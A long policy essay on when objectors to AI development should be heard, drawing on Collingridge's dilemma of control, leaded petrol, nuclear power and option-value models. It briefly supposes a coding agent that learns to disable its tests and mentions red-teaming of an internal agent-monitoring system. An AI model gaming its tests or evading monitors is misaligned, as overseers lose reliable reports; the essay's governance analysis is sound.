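# When in AI development should safety and legal objectors gain influence?

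## Who the objectors are, and the stages at which they can act

Building a large AI model takes many months and many decisions about its purpose, its training data, how to train it, who may use it first and when to release it to the public. Most people on such a project want it to succeed. Others ask what harm the model may cause and which laws it may break, either because that is their job or because they are concerned. These objectors include safety researchers, lawyers, ethics and policy staff, outside evaluators, and groups the model will affect. A company can hear them when the project is only an idea, during training, before employees start to use the model, before release, or after something has gone wrong. People disagree about which stage is right.

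Those who want objections to come later argue that little is known at the outset. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that whoever wants to stop them must first make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Thierer adds that policy based on imagined worst cases also prevents the best cases, and that this loss is hard to see because people don't miss products that were never built. Thierer's example is the ban on commercial use of the early Internet, which lasted until 1989. The officials behind it probably meant well and could not imagine what they were delaying. The management scholars Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) add that markets already reward innovation too little, so overly strong AI regulation cuts experimentation further.

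AI developers have their own version of this argument. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI writes that it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now prefers to release models in steps and learn from each one how to make the next one safe. After giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and other models for two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. On this view, early objectors have to guess which harms will occur and may well be wrong.

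Advocates of early objection reply that by the time the evidence is in, the important choices have been made. The political theorist Winner (1986) held in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before equipment, investment and habit fix their choices. In January 2025 the nonprofit evaluator METR made a related argument about AI in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR said that testing just before release suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer, but that a powerful AI model can do harm before then. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and it may pursue unintended goals during training or in-house use.

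The problem is hard because both camps can be right about their facts. The technology scholar David Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, in which a technology's harms become known only after it has become hard to change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments.

The two camps are also closer than their slogans suggest. Thierer criticises public officials whose permission inventors must seek, not colleagues who raise doubts, and welcomes social pressure and voluntary self-regulation. OpenAI says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that it runs safety tests throughout training. METR considers testing before release necessary but not sufficient. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who is objecting, to what, and with what power.

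### What different objectors know

Lawyers apply existing rules, so they can often decide whether a plan is allowed before any model exists. For example, a company lawyer can take a list of the websites from which engineers plan to collect text and ask whether the licences permit copying and whether the pages contain personal data.

Safety researchers usually work by experiment. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, or will work around a restriction that blocks its task, they need a model to test, preferably in nearly the form that people will use. Forecasts are a weak substitute for testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that even tests on a finished model do not reliably predict how it will perform in real use.

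The contrast has exceptions in both directions. Some legal questions have to wait for a model, such as whether it reproduces protected text word for word. Some rules are also too vague to settle a question on paper. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that new laws in California and New York both address companies' internal use of their models but leave key trigger words such as "extensively" undefined. A lawyer advising on that point also has to forecast, in this case how regulators will act. And a safety researcher can sometimes reject a plan without any test, such as a plan to give an unsupervised program the passwords to a company's live servers.

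Ethics and policy staff ask whether a project's purpose is acceptable and who stands to lose from it. They can ask this on the project's first day, but their answers rest on judgement, which builders can dispute more easily than a statute or a test result.

Outside evaluators are independent, but they know only what the company lets them examine. Some of their work can't be done from published documents. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor and secure its in-house AI agents (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026).

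Affected groups know their own circumstances, which designers may never have considered. Winner cites the disabled people's movement in the United States in the 1970s, whose members showed how buses, buildings, sidewalks and plumbing shut them out of public life. These barriers resulted mostly from long neglect rather than intent. Disabled people could have told the designers about them before construction began. People with such knowledge can contribute early, but often they are not invited to or do not even know that the project exists.

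### From purpose to monitoring

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release, and describes them as overlapping in practice. Objections are easier to place in time if the choice of purpose is added as a first stage and deployment is split into use inside the company, limited release and general release.

**Choice of purpose.** Managers decide, for instance, whether to build an assistant that answers questions or an agent that acts on its own. They know the market they want to reach, the laws in force and how earlier models behaved, but they can only guess about the new model. Changing course takes some meetings and a new plan.

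**Choice of data.** A typical decision is whether to filter out copyrighted pages or text containing dangerous knowledge. The engineers can inspect the sources, but they cannot yet see how the data will affect the model. Changing the decision before training requires more collecting and filtering. Changing it afterwards takes far more work, because deleting a document from the dataset does not remove what the model has learned from it.

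**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text and other data. Developers decide whether to start a run of a given size. A run lasts weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers can test unfinished versions along the way, but these lack the later training that shapes how the product behaves. They may have to repeat the run to reverse a choice built into it.

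In **post-training**, developers shape the model's conduct, including which requests it refuses and how far it may act without approval. They alternate training and testing until the results satisfy them. A correction takes a lot of labour but only moderate computing power, so it costs much less than a new pretraining run. This is the first stage at which a safety researcher can demonstrate a fault in something close to the finished product.

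**Internal deployment.** The developer's own staff and systems begin to use the model, before or without any public release. The developer decides which files the model can read, which code it can change, and which programs it can run. By then the developer has test results, and each day of use adds experience of the model doing real work. Access can be withdrawn quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the company paused internal use of a model and later restored limited access. However, code that a model wrote before a pause stays in the developer's systems until someone finds and replaces it.

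**Limited release.** The company decides which outsiders get the model first and on what terms. It can draw on its own experience with the model and, soon, on that of its first customers. It can still end their access, but doing so would break some agreements and annoy partners.

**General release.** The most important decision is whether to keep the model on the company's own servers or to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The company knows a good deal about the model but less about how millions of people will use it. It can shut down a service it hosts, although this will hurt customers who have built products on it. Once the weights are published, the company cannot recall them, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

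**Monitoring.** After release, staff decide which patterns of use call for a response. This is the first stage at which they have evidence from the whole range of users. Adding a filter or training the model further takes fairly few resources and does not require another pretraining run, but the harm already done may be permanent.

Reversing a decision therefore becomes much harder with pretraining, easier again for anything that post-training can fix, and impossible once the weights are published. According to METR, closing a public service ends the misuse that went through it, and stopping internal use ends the risks of that use, but stopping a training run leaves the danger of theft for as long as the company keeps the weights. In that respect, training is harder to reverse than release through a hosted service, even though it comes first.

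### Internal deployment as a stage of its own

Product safety rules traditionally apply at the moment of sale, and for most goods little happens between production and sale. With AI models, that interval can be long, and the developer may use the model heavily during it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available in-house for six months before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

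The in-house model may also differ from the one customers use. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request and use for research. They also describe internal models with permissions no customer would get, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. Stix and colleagues are more cautious. They found no public evidence of what internal models could access, and argue from incentives that safeguards can reduce a model's usefulness and that a company has less reason to polish a tool for its own staff than a product for sale.

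Definitions of internal deployment differ. Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed when it is available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if the public can use the same model. The difference matters to objectors because, under the narrower definition, any review tied to internal deployment ends on the day of release, while the model may go on helping to build its successor for months. This report uses the narrower definition, which covers use before or without public release, but the work that worries Charnock and colleagues can continue after release.

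### Voice, gate and veto

Objectors' influence can vary in strength as well as timing. Voice is the right to learn about a project, be heard and propose changes, without the power to stop it. A gate is a fixed point that a project may pass only after reviewers have finished their work and someone has made a decision. The decision-maker may be a manager who overrules the reviewers. A veto is the power to stop a project, or a stage of it, against its builders' wishes.

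Suppose a company plans a coding agent that will accept a task in plain English, edit the company's software, test the result and deploy it without human approval. At the first planning meeting, a safety researcher objects that the agent might learn to disable the tests instead of passing them.

If the researcher has voice, they will probably propose keeping the tests where the agent cannot edit them and having a person approve each change. The builders may accept or refuse. If the original design would have done no serious harm, the company has lost an hour and perhaps some convenience.

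A gate at the same moment would hold up the project until a review was complete. Reviewers could check the planned permissions and the licences of the training code, but they could not test whether the agent tampers with tests, because the agent would not exist yet. That test belongs at a gate between post-training and internal deployment.

With a veto, the researcher could end the project at the planning meeting on suspicion alone. If the suspicion was right, the company has avoided the harm having spent almost nothing. If it was wrong, nobody will find out, because nobody will build the agent, whereas people can discover a mistaken proposal from the product it leads to.

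Winner distinguished between the yes-or-no choice of whether to adopt a technology and the later choices about its features. A power company, for example, may win permission for a new line and still face a fight over its route and tower design. A veto applies to the yes-or-no choice, while voice mostly affects features, which are easiest to change at the start. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) discusses the complaint against "vetocracy", which is that points where somebody can block a project accumulate until little gets built. This is an argument against vetoes, and against gates if there are many, but it has little force against an early hearing. The weakness of voice is that builders can listen to objectors and still change nothing.

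### One question for each harm

The coding agent could do several kinds of harm, and they do not begin at the same time.

| Harm | Earliest point at which it can occur | What an objector can examine before then |
|---|---|---|
| The company copies code without a licence | Data collection | The list of sources and their licences |
| Thieves steal the model | During pretraining, once the weights are useful | Security measures; forecasts of what the model will be able to do |
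| The agent damages the company's own systems | Internal deployment, possibly training | Planned permissions; tests on a model in a sealed environment |
| Customers use the agent to write malicious software | Limited release | Tests of the model; experience from internal use |
| Junior programmers lose work | Wide adoption | Economic forecasts |

An objection can prevent a harm only if it comes before the point in the middle column, and it can rest on more than suspicion only once the material in the right-hand column is available. Both conditions can be met for unlicensed copying, because the lawyer can read the licences before anyone copies a file, so even a veto at that point would rest on evidence. Theft is harder, because security has to be in place before anyone can measure how dangerous the stolen model would be. Reviewers at a gate before pretraining can check the security, but they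 have to take the value of the model it protects on trust. For damage by the agent itself, most of the useful evidence appears after post-training, and reviewers at a gate just before internal deployment can still use it in time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that economists disagree about how large AI's effect on employment will be. Testing a single model won't settle the question. Programmers would have good reason to ask to be heard while a company is still deciding whether its AI agent should replace junior staff or assist them. But a veto at that stage would stop the project because of a forecast that may be wrong.

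## Collingridge's argument that control comes too early or too late

Stopping a coding agent because of a forecast about jobs is the kind of early control that Collingridge thought nobody could justify. He described the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and writers on both sides of the timing question still cite it. But much of the book is about a way out of the dilemma, and that part is more useful to someone objecting at the start of a project.

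### The argument

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs the argument premise by premise. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. Early on they can change it easily, but they know too little about its social consequences to justify controlling it. Later they can see the consequences, but control "has become costly and slow". Because the two conditions seldom hold at the same time, attempts at control seldom succeed.

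Collingridge uses the car as an example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution, lead in petrol, the drain on a non-renewable resource or the effects on social life. Today these effects are well known, but the design and use of cars are very hard to change.

Croy's reconstruction ends with the conclusion that control is either impossible or not feasible. Collingridge himself wrote only that control is "difficult, and not rarely impossible", which leaves room for exceptions. His first premise also concerns only the evidence that would *warrant control*. An objector who asks for a small change to a design needs much less evidence than one who wants to end the project. The dilemma is therefore a serious problem for giving objectors a veto early in development, but only a minor one for letting them raise concerns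 at that stage.

### How a technology becomes hard to change

Collingridge called the later problem entrenchment, in which other products and businesses adjust to a technology until changing it means changing them as well. One of his cases was lead in petrol, whose history Needleman and Gee tell in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In the early 1920s General Motors had a powerful new engine in which the fuel ignited too soon, a fault known as knock. The company's chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that tetraethyl lead cured it. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained the additive. Carmakers could design engines that relied on it, and refiners and dealers had built their trade around it.

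Industry also had money to lose. Sutton's history of leaded petrol describes how Needleman measured lead in the milk teeth of thousands of children. Those living in heavy traffic areas had up to five times as much as children in leafy suburbs, and the more exposed children scored an average of four points lower on IQ tests. When these results began to appear in 1979, the Lead Industries Association asked Congress to abandon or delay its planned legislation.

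Collingridge used the term *control cost* for what it takes to correct a mistaken decision. His main example of a technology with a high control cost was nuclear power, because of its large units, long construction times, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure.

A power company that expects demand to grow by 1,000 megawatts in ten years can order one big reactor or add a 100-megawatt plant each year. If demand grows by only 300 megawatts, a company adding small plants will notice after three or four years and stop ordering, while one that ordered the reactor will have a half-built or idle station. Collingridge would call the small-plant choice *insensitive to error*, because the company finds and corrects its mistake quickly and ends up not much worse off than if it had forecast correctly. The small plants may well produce more expensive electricity, and Collingridge accepted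 that flexibility usually costs money.

Collingridge explained why planners would choose the reactor partly by the *hedging circle*. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume high growth in demand and build for it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more. Demand rises to meet the forecast, which seems to prove the planners right, and they make the next forecast in the same way. Small plants and energy saving look like the risky choice throughout, because planners count only running short as a mistake.

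In a later book on nuclear power (1983), Collingridge concluded that governments should stop developing the breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it burns. He was willing to veto a technology early because nobody could cheaply reverse the decision to adopt it. He could judge that from the design, without forecasting any particular harm.

### Correcting mistakes instead of forecasting them

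Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, compare Collingridge's book with how later writers on "responsible innovation" use it. Responsible innovation is a movement in research policy to have scientists and funders consider social effects as they work. Writers in this field often cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of the argument. Many treat the dilemma as a problem of missing early information, to be solved by anticipating consequences and involving the public "upstream", before research takes its direction.

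Collingridge doubted that this could work. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thought that people always make mistakes and should look for them. He argued that early in a technology's life people decide under ignorance, meaning that they cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He therefore recommended decisions with high *corrigibility*, where people can discover quickly and cheaply that a decision was wrong, and the damage in the meantime is small and easy to repair. In AI safety, the same word describes a system that accepts correction.

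The practical advice that follows is to keep several technical options open, prefer small units and low fixed costs, and avoid decisions that cannot be taken in small steps. Scrutiny should continue for as long as debate is possible, even when a technology is already entrenched. Some of this has to happen at the very beginning. An early objector who follows Collingridge can ask how the company would notice that the coding agent was doing harm, and how long it would take to switch it off and undo its work, without having to predict what the harm will be.

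Croy objects that this brings forecasting back in, because corrigibility costs money and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody knew there would be anything to monitor. Mistakes are certain, but they may be trivial, and in a race for a cure a less flexible approach may be better. Croy would have developers include some corrigible options among those they pursue, but not require every option to be corrigible.

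This objection is fair where flexibility is expensive, as with power stations, but weaker where a correctable design takes little extra money or work. For example, keeping the coding agent's tests where the agent cannot edit them takes so little work that nobody needs a forecast to justify it.

Genus and Stirling find a different gap in Collingridge's argument. He wanted decisions to involve people who are usually left out, and in 1992 he described good trial and error as the work of groups that share power, "each having a veto". But he never explained how to decide in advance who counts as affected, how to bring them in, or how they could influence a decision against stronger interests. This omission is serious for AI because a company can easily identify its own lawyers but can hardly name the workers its product will affect before it has chosen a market.

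### What people knew about lead in the 1920s

Leaded petrol also tests the premise that too little is known early on. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the industry about this, Midgley answered that General Motors had given the matter serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Within about two years of the start of production, about a dozen workers who made the additive had died.

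In May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed. The manufacturer, the Ethyl Corporation, suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In this report's terms, the objectors had voice at the conference and then a gate while sales were suspended.

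The committee had seven months and examined 252 people, including garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might reveal chronic disease and urged that research continue. The Public Health Service never did that research. Needleman and Gee report that Ethyl and General Motors conducted and paid for all studies of the additive for the next 40 years. The leading researcher, Robert Kehoe, first compared workers who handled the additive with colleagues in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead was natural and could not be very harmful. Genus and Stirling record that Collingridge thought errors were harder to find when a few such experts dominated a field.

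The objectors also were not asking the country to give up better engines. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on petrol blended with 30% alcohol and praised the blend for not knocking, though he estimated that making alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. After the company invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed.

Collingridge's premise is half right here. In 1925 the objectors knew that lead was a cumulative poison but not how much of it would reach a child on the pavement. The committee admitted this gap, and the government then failed to arrange independent research to fill it. That failure supports his remedy of continued scrutiny better than his premise. However, Needleman and Gee's chapter comes from a European Environment Agency collection about early warnings that were ignored, and cases chosen that way cannot be used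 to estimate how many early warnings turned out to be false alarms.

### Risks that people managed anyway

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson argues that industrial countries have controlled their dangerous technologies much better than they would have if the dilemma held everywhere. He considers separately how well people understand each risk and how able they are to act on it, which suggests three kinds of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that have given them trouble.

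| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Managed fairly well** | | | |
| New technology, familiar way of doing harm | Good, because people can measure the flows of energy and materials | Ordinary regulation, often after a delay | Pollutants from combustion |
| Complex system with precaution built in | Poor at first, better with experience | Strong: competent operators and a limited number of sites or standard designs | Nuclear power, civil aviation |
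| Extreme risk from research itself | Very poor | Strong: funding rules, moratoria, small expert communities | Early gene splicing, particle colliders |
| **Hard to manage** | | | |
| Newly discovered way of doing harm | Disputed at first | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Refrigerant gases and the ozone layer |
| Harm that depends on how people react | Poor until use is wide | Weak, because rules must reach users' behaviour | Smartphones and driving |
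| Loosely defined technology | Differs widely within the category | Rules miss their target or are easy to evade | AI, nanotechnology |

The first row answers Collingridge's premise that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on. A new technology can do harm in an old way, and "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". Parson concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does. Leaded petrol is an awkward case for this view, because physicians had known since antiquity that lead damages the mind, yet control still took half a century. Parson allows that advocates of control often lose the first dispute or two. Regulation catches up later, which counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is limited or reversible.

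Collingridge and Parson disagree most sharply about nuclear power, which Collingridge took as his model of an uncontrollable technology and Parson presents as a safety success. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed the public to so little radiation that no deaths are projected. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and a United Nations estimate projects about 4,000 premature deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Engineers could not calculate every path to an accident, so they built several layers of protection into nuclear plants, and almost nobody opposed strict control in principle.

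Collingridge and Parson can both be right, because they have different mistakes in mind. Parson's figures concern accidents, while Collingridge was mainly worried that a country which had chosen the wrong energy source could not afford to switch, a problem that a low death toll does not address. Parson also concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge rare disasters, and that waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons remain unresolved. Still, the record shows that people can act before they fully understand a danger. They have to act during design, since redundant safety systems are difficult to add to a finished reactor.

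The third row includes a case in which objectors stopped work at an early stage. In the 1970s researchers suspended some of the first gene-splicing experiments while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and the field survived. Parson admits that nobody can tell whether the assessment was sound or humanity was just lucky.

### Between early and late

Other critics reject the choice between early and late control. Genus and Stirling cite Asle Kiran, who finds the contrast between upstream and downstream too simple because people work out what a technology is for while they develop it, so outsiders can contribute in midstream. Constructive technology assessment, which brings users and critics into design, grew out of similar thinking. Croy argues similarly that prediction improves by degrees. An engineer in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars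 far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars.

AI development includes a long period between post-training and release when the developer can test the model and no customer yet depends on it. For any harm that such tests can reveal, this period meets both of Collingridge's conditions for control, because the developer can discover the harm and still change the model. The dilemma remains for harms that appear only when millions of people use the model.

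It also matters whether "early" refers to a technology or to a single product. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) defends regulation with the examples of drugs and aircraft. The United States required rigorous clinical trials after thalidomide caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies. A passenger's chance of a fatal crash on each departure was 1 in 25,000 in the United States and Canada in 1959, and has recently been about 1 in 29 million in the United States and the EU. Better engines and instruments must account for part of that improvement, so the figures cannot show how much regulation contributed.

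These rules came late for the drug and aircraft industries, after many deaths, but they apply early to each new product, before anyone sells it. Knowledge from past products is therefore available while the next one is still easy to change. AI companies release new models often, so objectors can use what the last model did as evidence about the next one, as long as the two are similar.

Ribeiro, Bengtsson and colleagues (2018) doubt that timing is the whole problem. In *Introducing the dilemma of societal alignment for inclusive and responsible research*, they add a second dilemma, which is how to align innovation with the needs of publics who disagree. Better forecasts would not remove this dilemma, because two people with the same employment figures can still disagree about whether a company should replace its junior programmers.

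### The case for leaving innovators alone

Collingridge's first premise, that nobody can know enough at the start to warrant intervening, supports opponents of early control. If it is true, people with the power to stop projects early will be acting on guesses. Thierer's case for permissionless innovation, which puts the burden of proof on the objector, follows from this. Eguiluz and colleagues quote the same objection to early control from the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which warns against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage".

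In *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation*, the physicist Richard Jones finds a deeper version of this argument in the work of the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that knowledge of what people need, and of what an invention could do for them, is scattered across countless individuals, who could not put much of it into words. No committee can collect this knowledge, but buyers' choices bring it together as entrepreneurs try things out. Hayek's friend Michael Polanyi made much the same argument about science, and thought that central direction would bring it almost to a standstill.

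Jones, who supports responsible innovation, also argues that failing to innovate can be irresponsible. A century ago Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed a process for fixing nitrogen from the air, and the German government paid about half the cost because it needed explosives. An objector who warned that the process would supply the munitions industry would have been right. But a veto on that ground would also have blocked the artificial fertiliser without which, on one estimate Jones cites, more than half the world's population would starve. Even a correct warning can therefore be a poor reason to stop a project. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, gives a more recent example of acting too soon, a 2001 moratorium after which the United States fell behind in stem-cell research.

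Jones replies to Hayek that markets give more weight to the wishes of people with more money, and so neglect the diseases of poor countries. The fertiliser story also supports patience more than free markets, because so much of the money came from a state at war.

Leaded petrol suggests two further replies. The first is that the exhaust was breathed by children, who were not the ones buying the petrol. The second is that buyers could hardly pool what they knew when the makers sold the additive as "ethyl", a name that omitted the word lead, and the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors in 1936 to stop criticising it. A follower of Hayek could fairly answer that this order came from a government body.

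The advice to release a product and learn from experience also assumes that harm appears soon. At the 1925 conference, a state health official argued that 27 months of public use without known poisonings proved leaded petrol safe. But lead accumulates in the body over years, so 27 months was too short to establish that.

Two imbalances affect who should carry the burden of proof. Thierer worries that nobody misses a product that was never built. Parson observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread over many people. The imbalance Parson describes is usually stronger before launch, because the builders are there to present a business plan and most of the people at risk are absent, so there is good reason to give objectors an early hearing, though not a veto.

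Parson goes further and would accept early controls on high-stakes technologies, even on research, before anyone knows exactly which controls are right, provided regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn. Regulation would then have to be easy to correct, much like the technologies Collingridge wanted. Parson acknowledges that this would shift power from elected bodies to technical experts.

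### Where AI's risks belong

Collingridge's two difficulties have recent counterparts in the debate on AI. Chesterman reviews a 2025 book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who rejects people's pessimistic assumptions that AI's future is either too speculative or too inevitable for decisions today to matter.

About ten years ago, Parson placed AI as a whole among the loosely defined technologies. When one name covers many different activities, debate polarises and rules miss their targets. It makes more sense to sort AI's risks one by one, and they belong in nearly every row of the table.

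Copying text without a licence is a familiar harm. Preventing the theft of a model, or damage by an agent inside the company, is somewhat like keeping a reactor safe, because a few expert organisations run the large training sites and could build in several layers of protection from the start. Chesterman confirms that a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. Nuclear engineers, however, worked amid general agreement that strict control was necessary. Chesterman finds no such consensus on AI, and says companies accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. For now, this kind of precaution depends heavily on whether objectors inside the companies can get it into the design.

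The abilities that a much larger training run may produce are most like the extreme risks of research, because that is where the least is known. The controls that Parson credits for those risks came from public funders and close-knit groups of scientists, and private companies in a race have much less of either. Drawing on Collingridge, Genus and Stirling add that competition narrows the options when every rival is trying to perfect the same design.

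Other harms depend on how people react. Eguiluz and colleagues cite a faked recording of a candidate that spread during Slovakia's 2023 elections, and automated decisions on credit and welfare that become hard to contest once institutions have built them into their procedures. They look to the EU's AI Act, particularly its regulatory sandboxes, where developers test systems under official supervision before selling them and the authorities can halt a test that reveals serious risks. Sandboxes suit Collingridge's remedy well because they help developers and authorities find errors while these are still easy to correct. They would help with a faulty credit-scoring system but would be much less likely to catch the Slovak recording, whose effect depended on voters and on the timing of an election.

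Published model weights resemble the gene-editing kits that worried Parson, which hobbyists could buy for about $200. Parson thought that once thousands of people have such a capability, the only two broad options are to intervene earlier in research and development or to give up and hope for the best. Anyone who objects to publishing a model's weights has to object before publication, based on whatever tests exist by then.

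## Models of when to act and when to wait for information

A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Economists studied irreversible steps like this long before anyone applied their work to AI. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that when a step is irreversible and useful information is expected, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value.

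### The value of keeping a choice open

Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often replace each uncertain quantity with its average and then choose the option with the highest total. Henry proved that planners who do this take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, shows why with the example of a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming. Preserving it permanently is worth 320 if it holds valuable species and 60 if it does not. Preserving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. To complete the example, suppose that the two cases are equally likely and that clearing the forest at once is worth 200.

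Preserving the forest permanently is then worth 190 on average, less than the 200 from clearing it, so a planner who must decide today will clear it. If the planner can wait to learn the forest's value, they will keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, which is worth 230 on average. The quasi-option value is the difference between 230 and 200, or 30.

Waiting is valuable only because it lets the decision-maker act differently in different cases. If nothing can be learned, delay gains nothing, as the OECD chapter points out. Arrow and Fisher did not think that irreversible steps were always wrong. If clearing the forest at once were worth 240, the government should clear it. American law already contains some of this reasoning. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, finds an implicit understanding of option value in the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes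 federal agencies study environmental effects before they act.

In AI development, the argument is strongest against publishing weights early. A company that first runs the model on its own servers learns from each month of use and can still publish later. The argument gives much less support to a veto at the first planning meeting, because cancelling a project can also be hard to reverse once the team moves on to other work. Waiting for test results before deciding keeps both choices open.

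Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. In the OECD chapter's example of global warming, waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that failures in AI may spread from system to system as diseases spread between people. Border closures work best before a virus has spread, when governments know little about it, and may no longer help by the time governments know more. An objector who expects a harm to spread that quickly has a good reason to ask for action on little evidence.

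### Where the information comes from

Waiting also helps only if the information arrives in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguished "independent learning", which needs no development, from "dependent learning", which does. Biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it, but an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether the California coast has enough oil offshore. When only development produces the information, the case for some development becomes stronger. Fisher and Hanemann thought that research could usually settle questions about environmental damage without development. Where it couldn't, they said, much would depend on how much development was needed to get the information.

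Two recent economic models of AI adoption make opposite assumptions on this point.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. Some sectors that have adopted it by then will be unable to switch back. As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that none will. A sector should adopt the technology once

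gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the long-run loss if it could not.

In the paper's illustration, the probability that the technology will cause a disaster (μ) starts at 20%. A disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it. Damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%. Under the best policy, adoption starts in the sectors where damage would be smallest and takes about 40 years to reach the whole economy.

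In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption should take almost 60 years if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%. Faster improvement calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay sacrifices little when the benefits are growing so fast. Private firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt too early. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

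In this model, people learn at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a reasonable simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before adoption is wide. They accept that people might learn more from early adoption, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a two-period model in which people can discover AI's harms only by using it. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals the rate of adoption, so nobody learns anything if nobody adopts it.

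In an example with invented values, b = 1, d = 4, and second-period results count at 0.9 of their value. A planner who cannot learn should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If the chance is 30%, full adoption in the first period loses 0.2 on average but reveals whether AI is harmful. If adoption is reversible, society will then keep AI only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63. This exceeds the expected first-period loss, so adopting at once is worthwhile.

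When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning from use can either lower or raise the best initial level of adoption. With the same values, a planner who cannot learn should adopt fully if the chance of harm is 20% and not at all if it is 26%. A planner who learns from use should start at about 69% of full adoption if the chance is 20% and 47% if it is 26%.

Gans then replaces learning by doing with "lab learning", in which researchers have a fixed chance of discovering the harm regardless of how many people use AI. The table gives the effect on first-period adoption, compared with a planner who cannot learn at all.

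| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists; faster for pessimists, unless they are very pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

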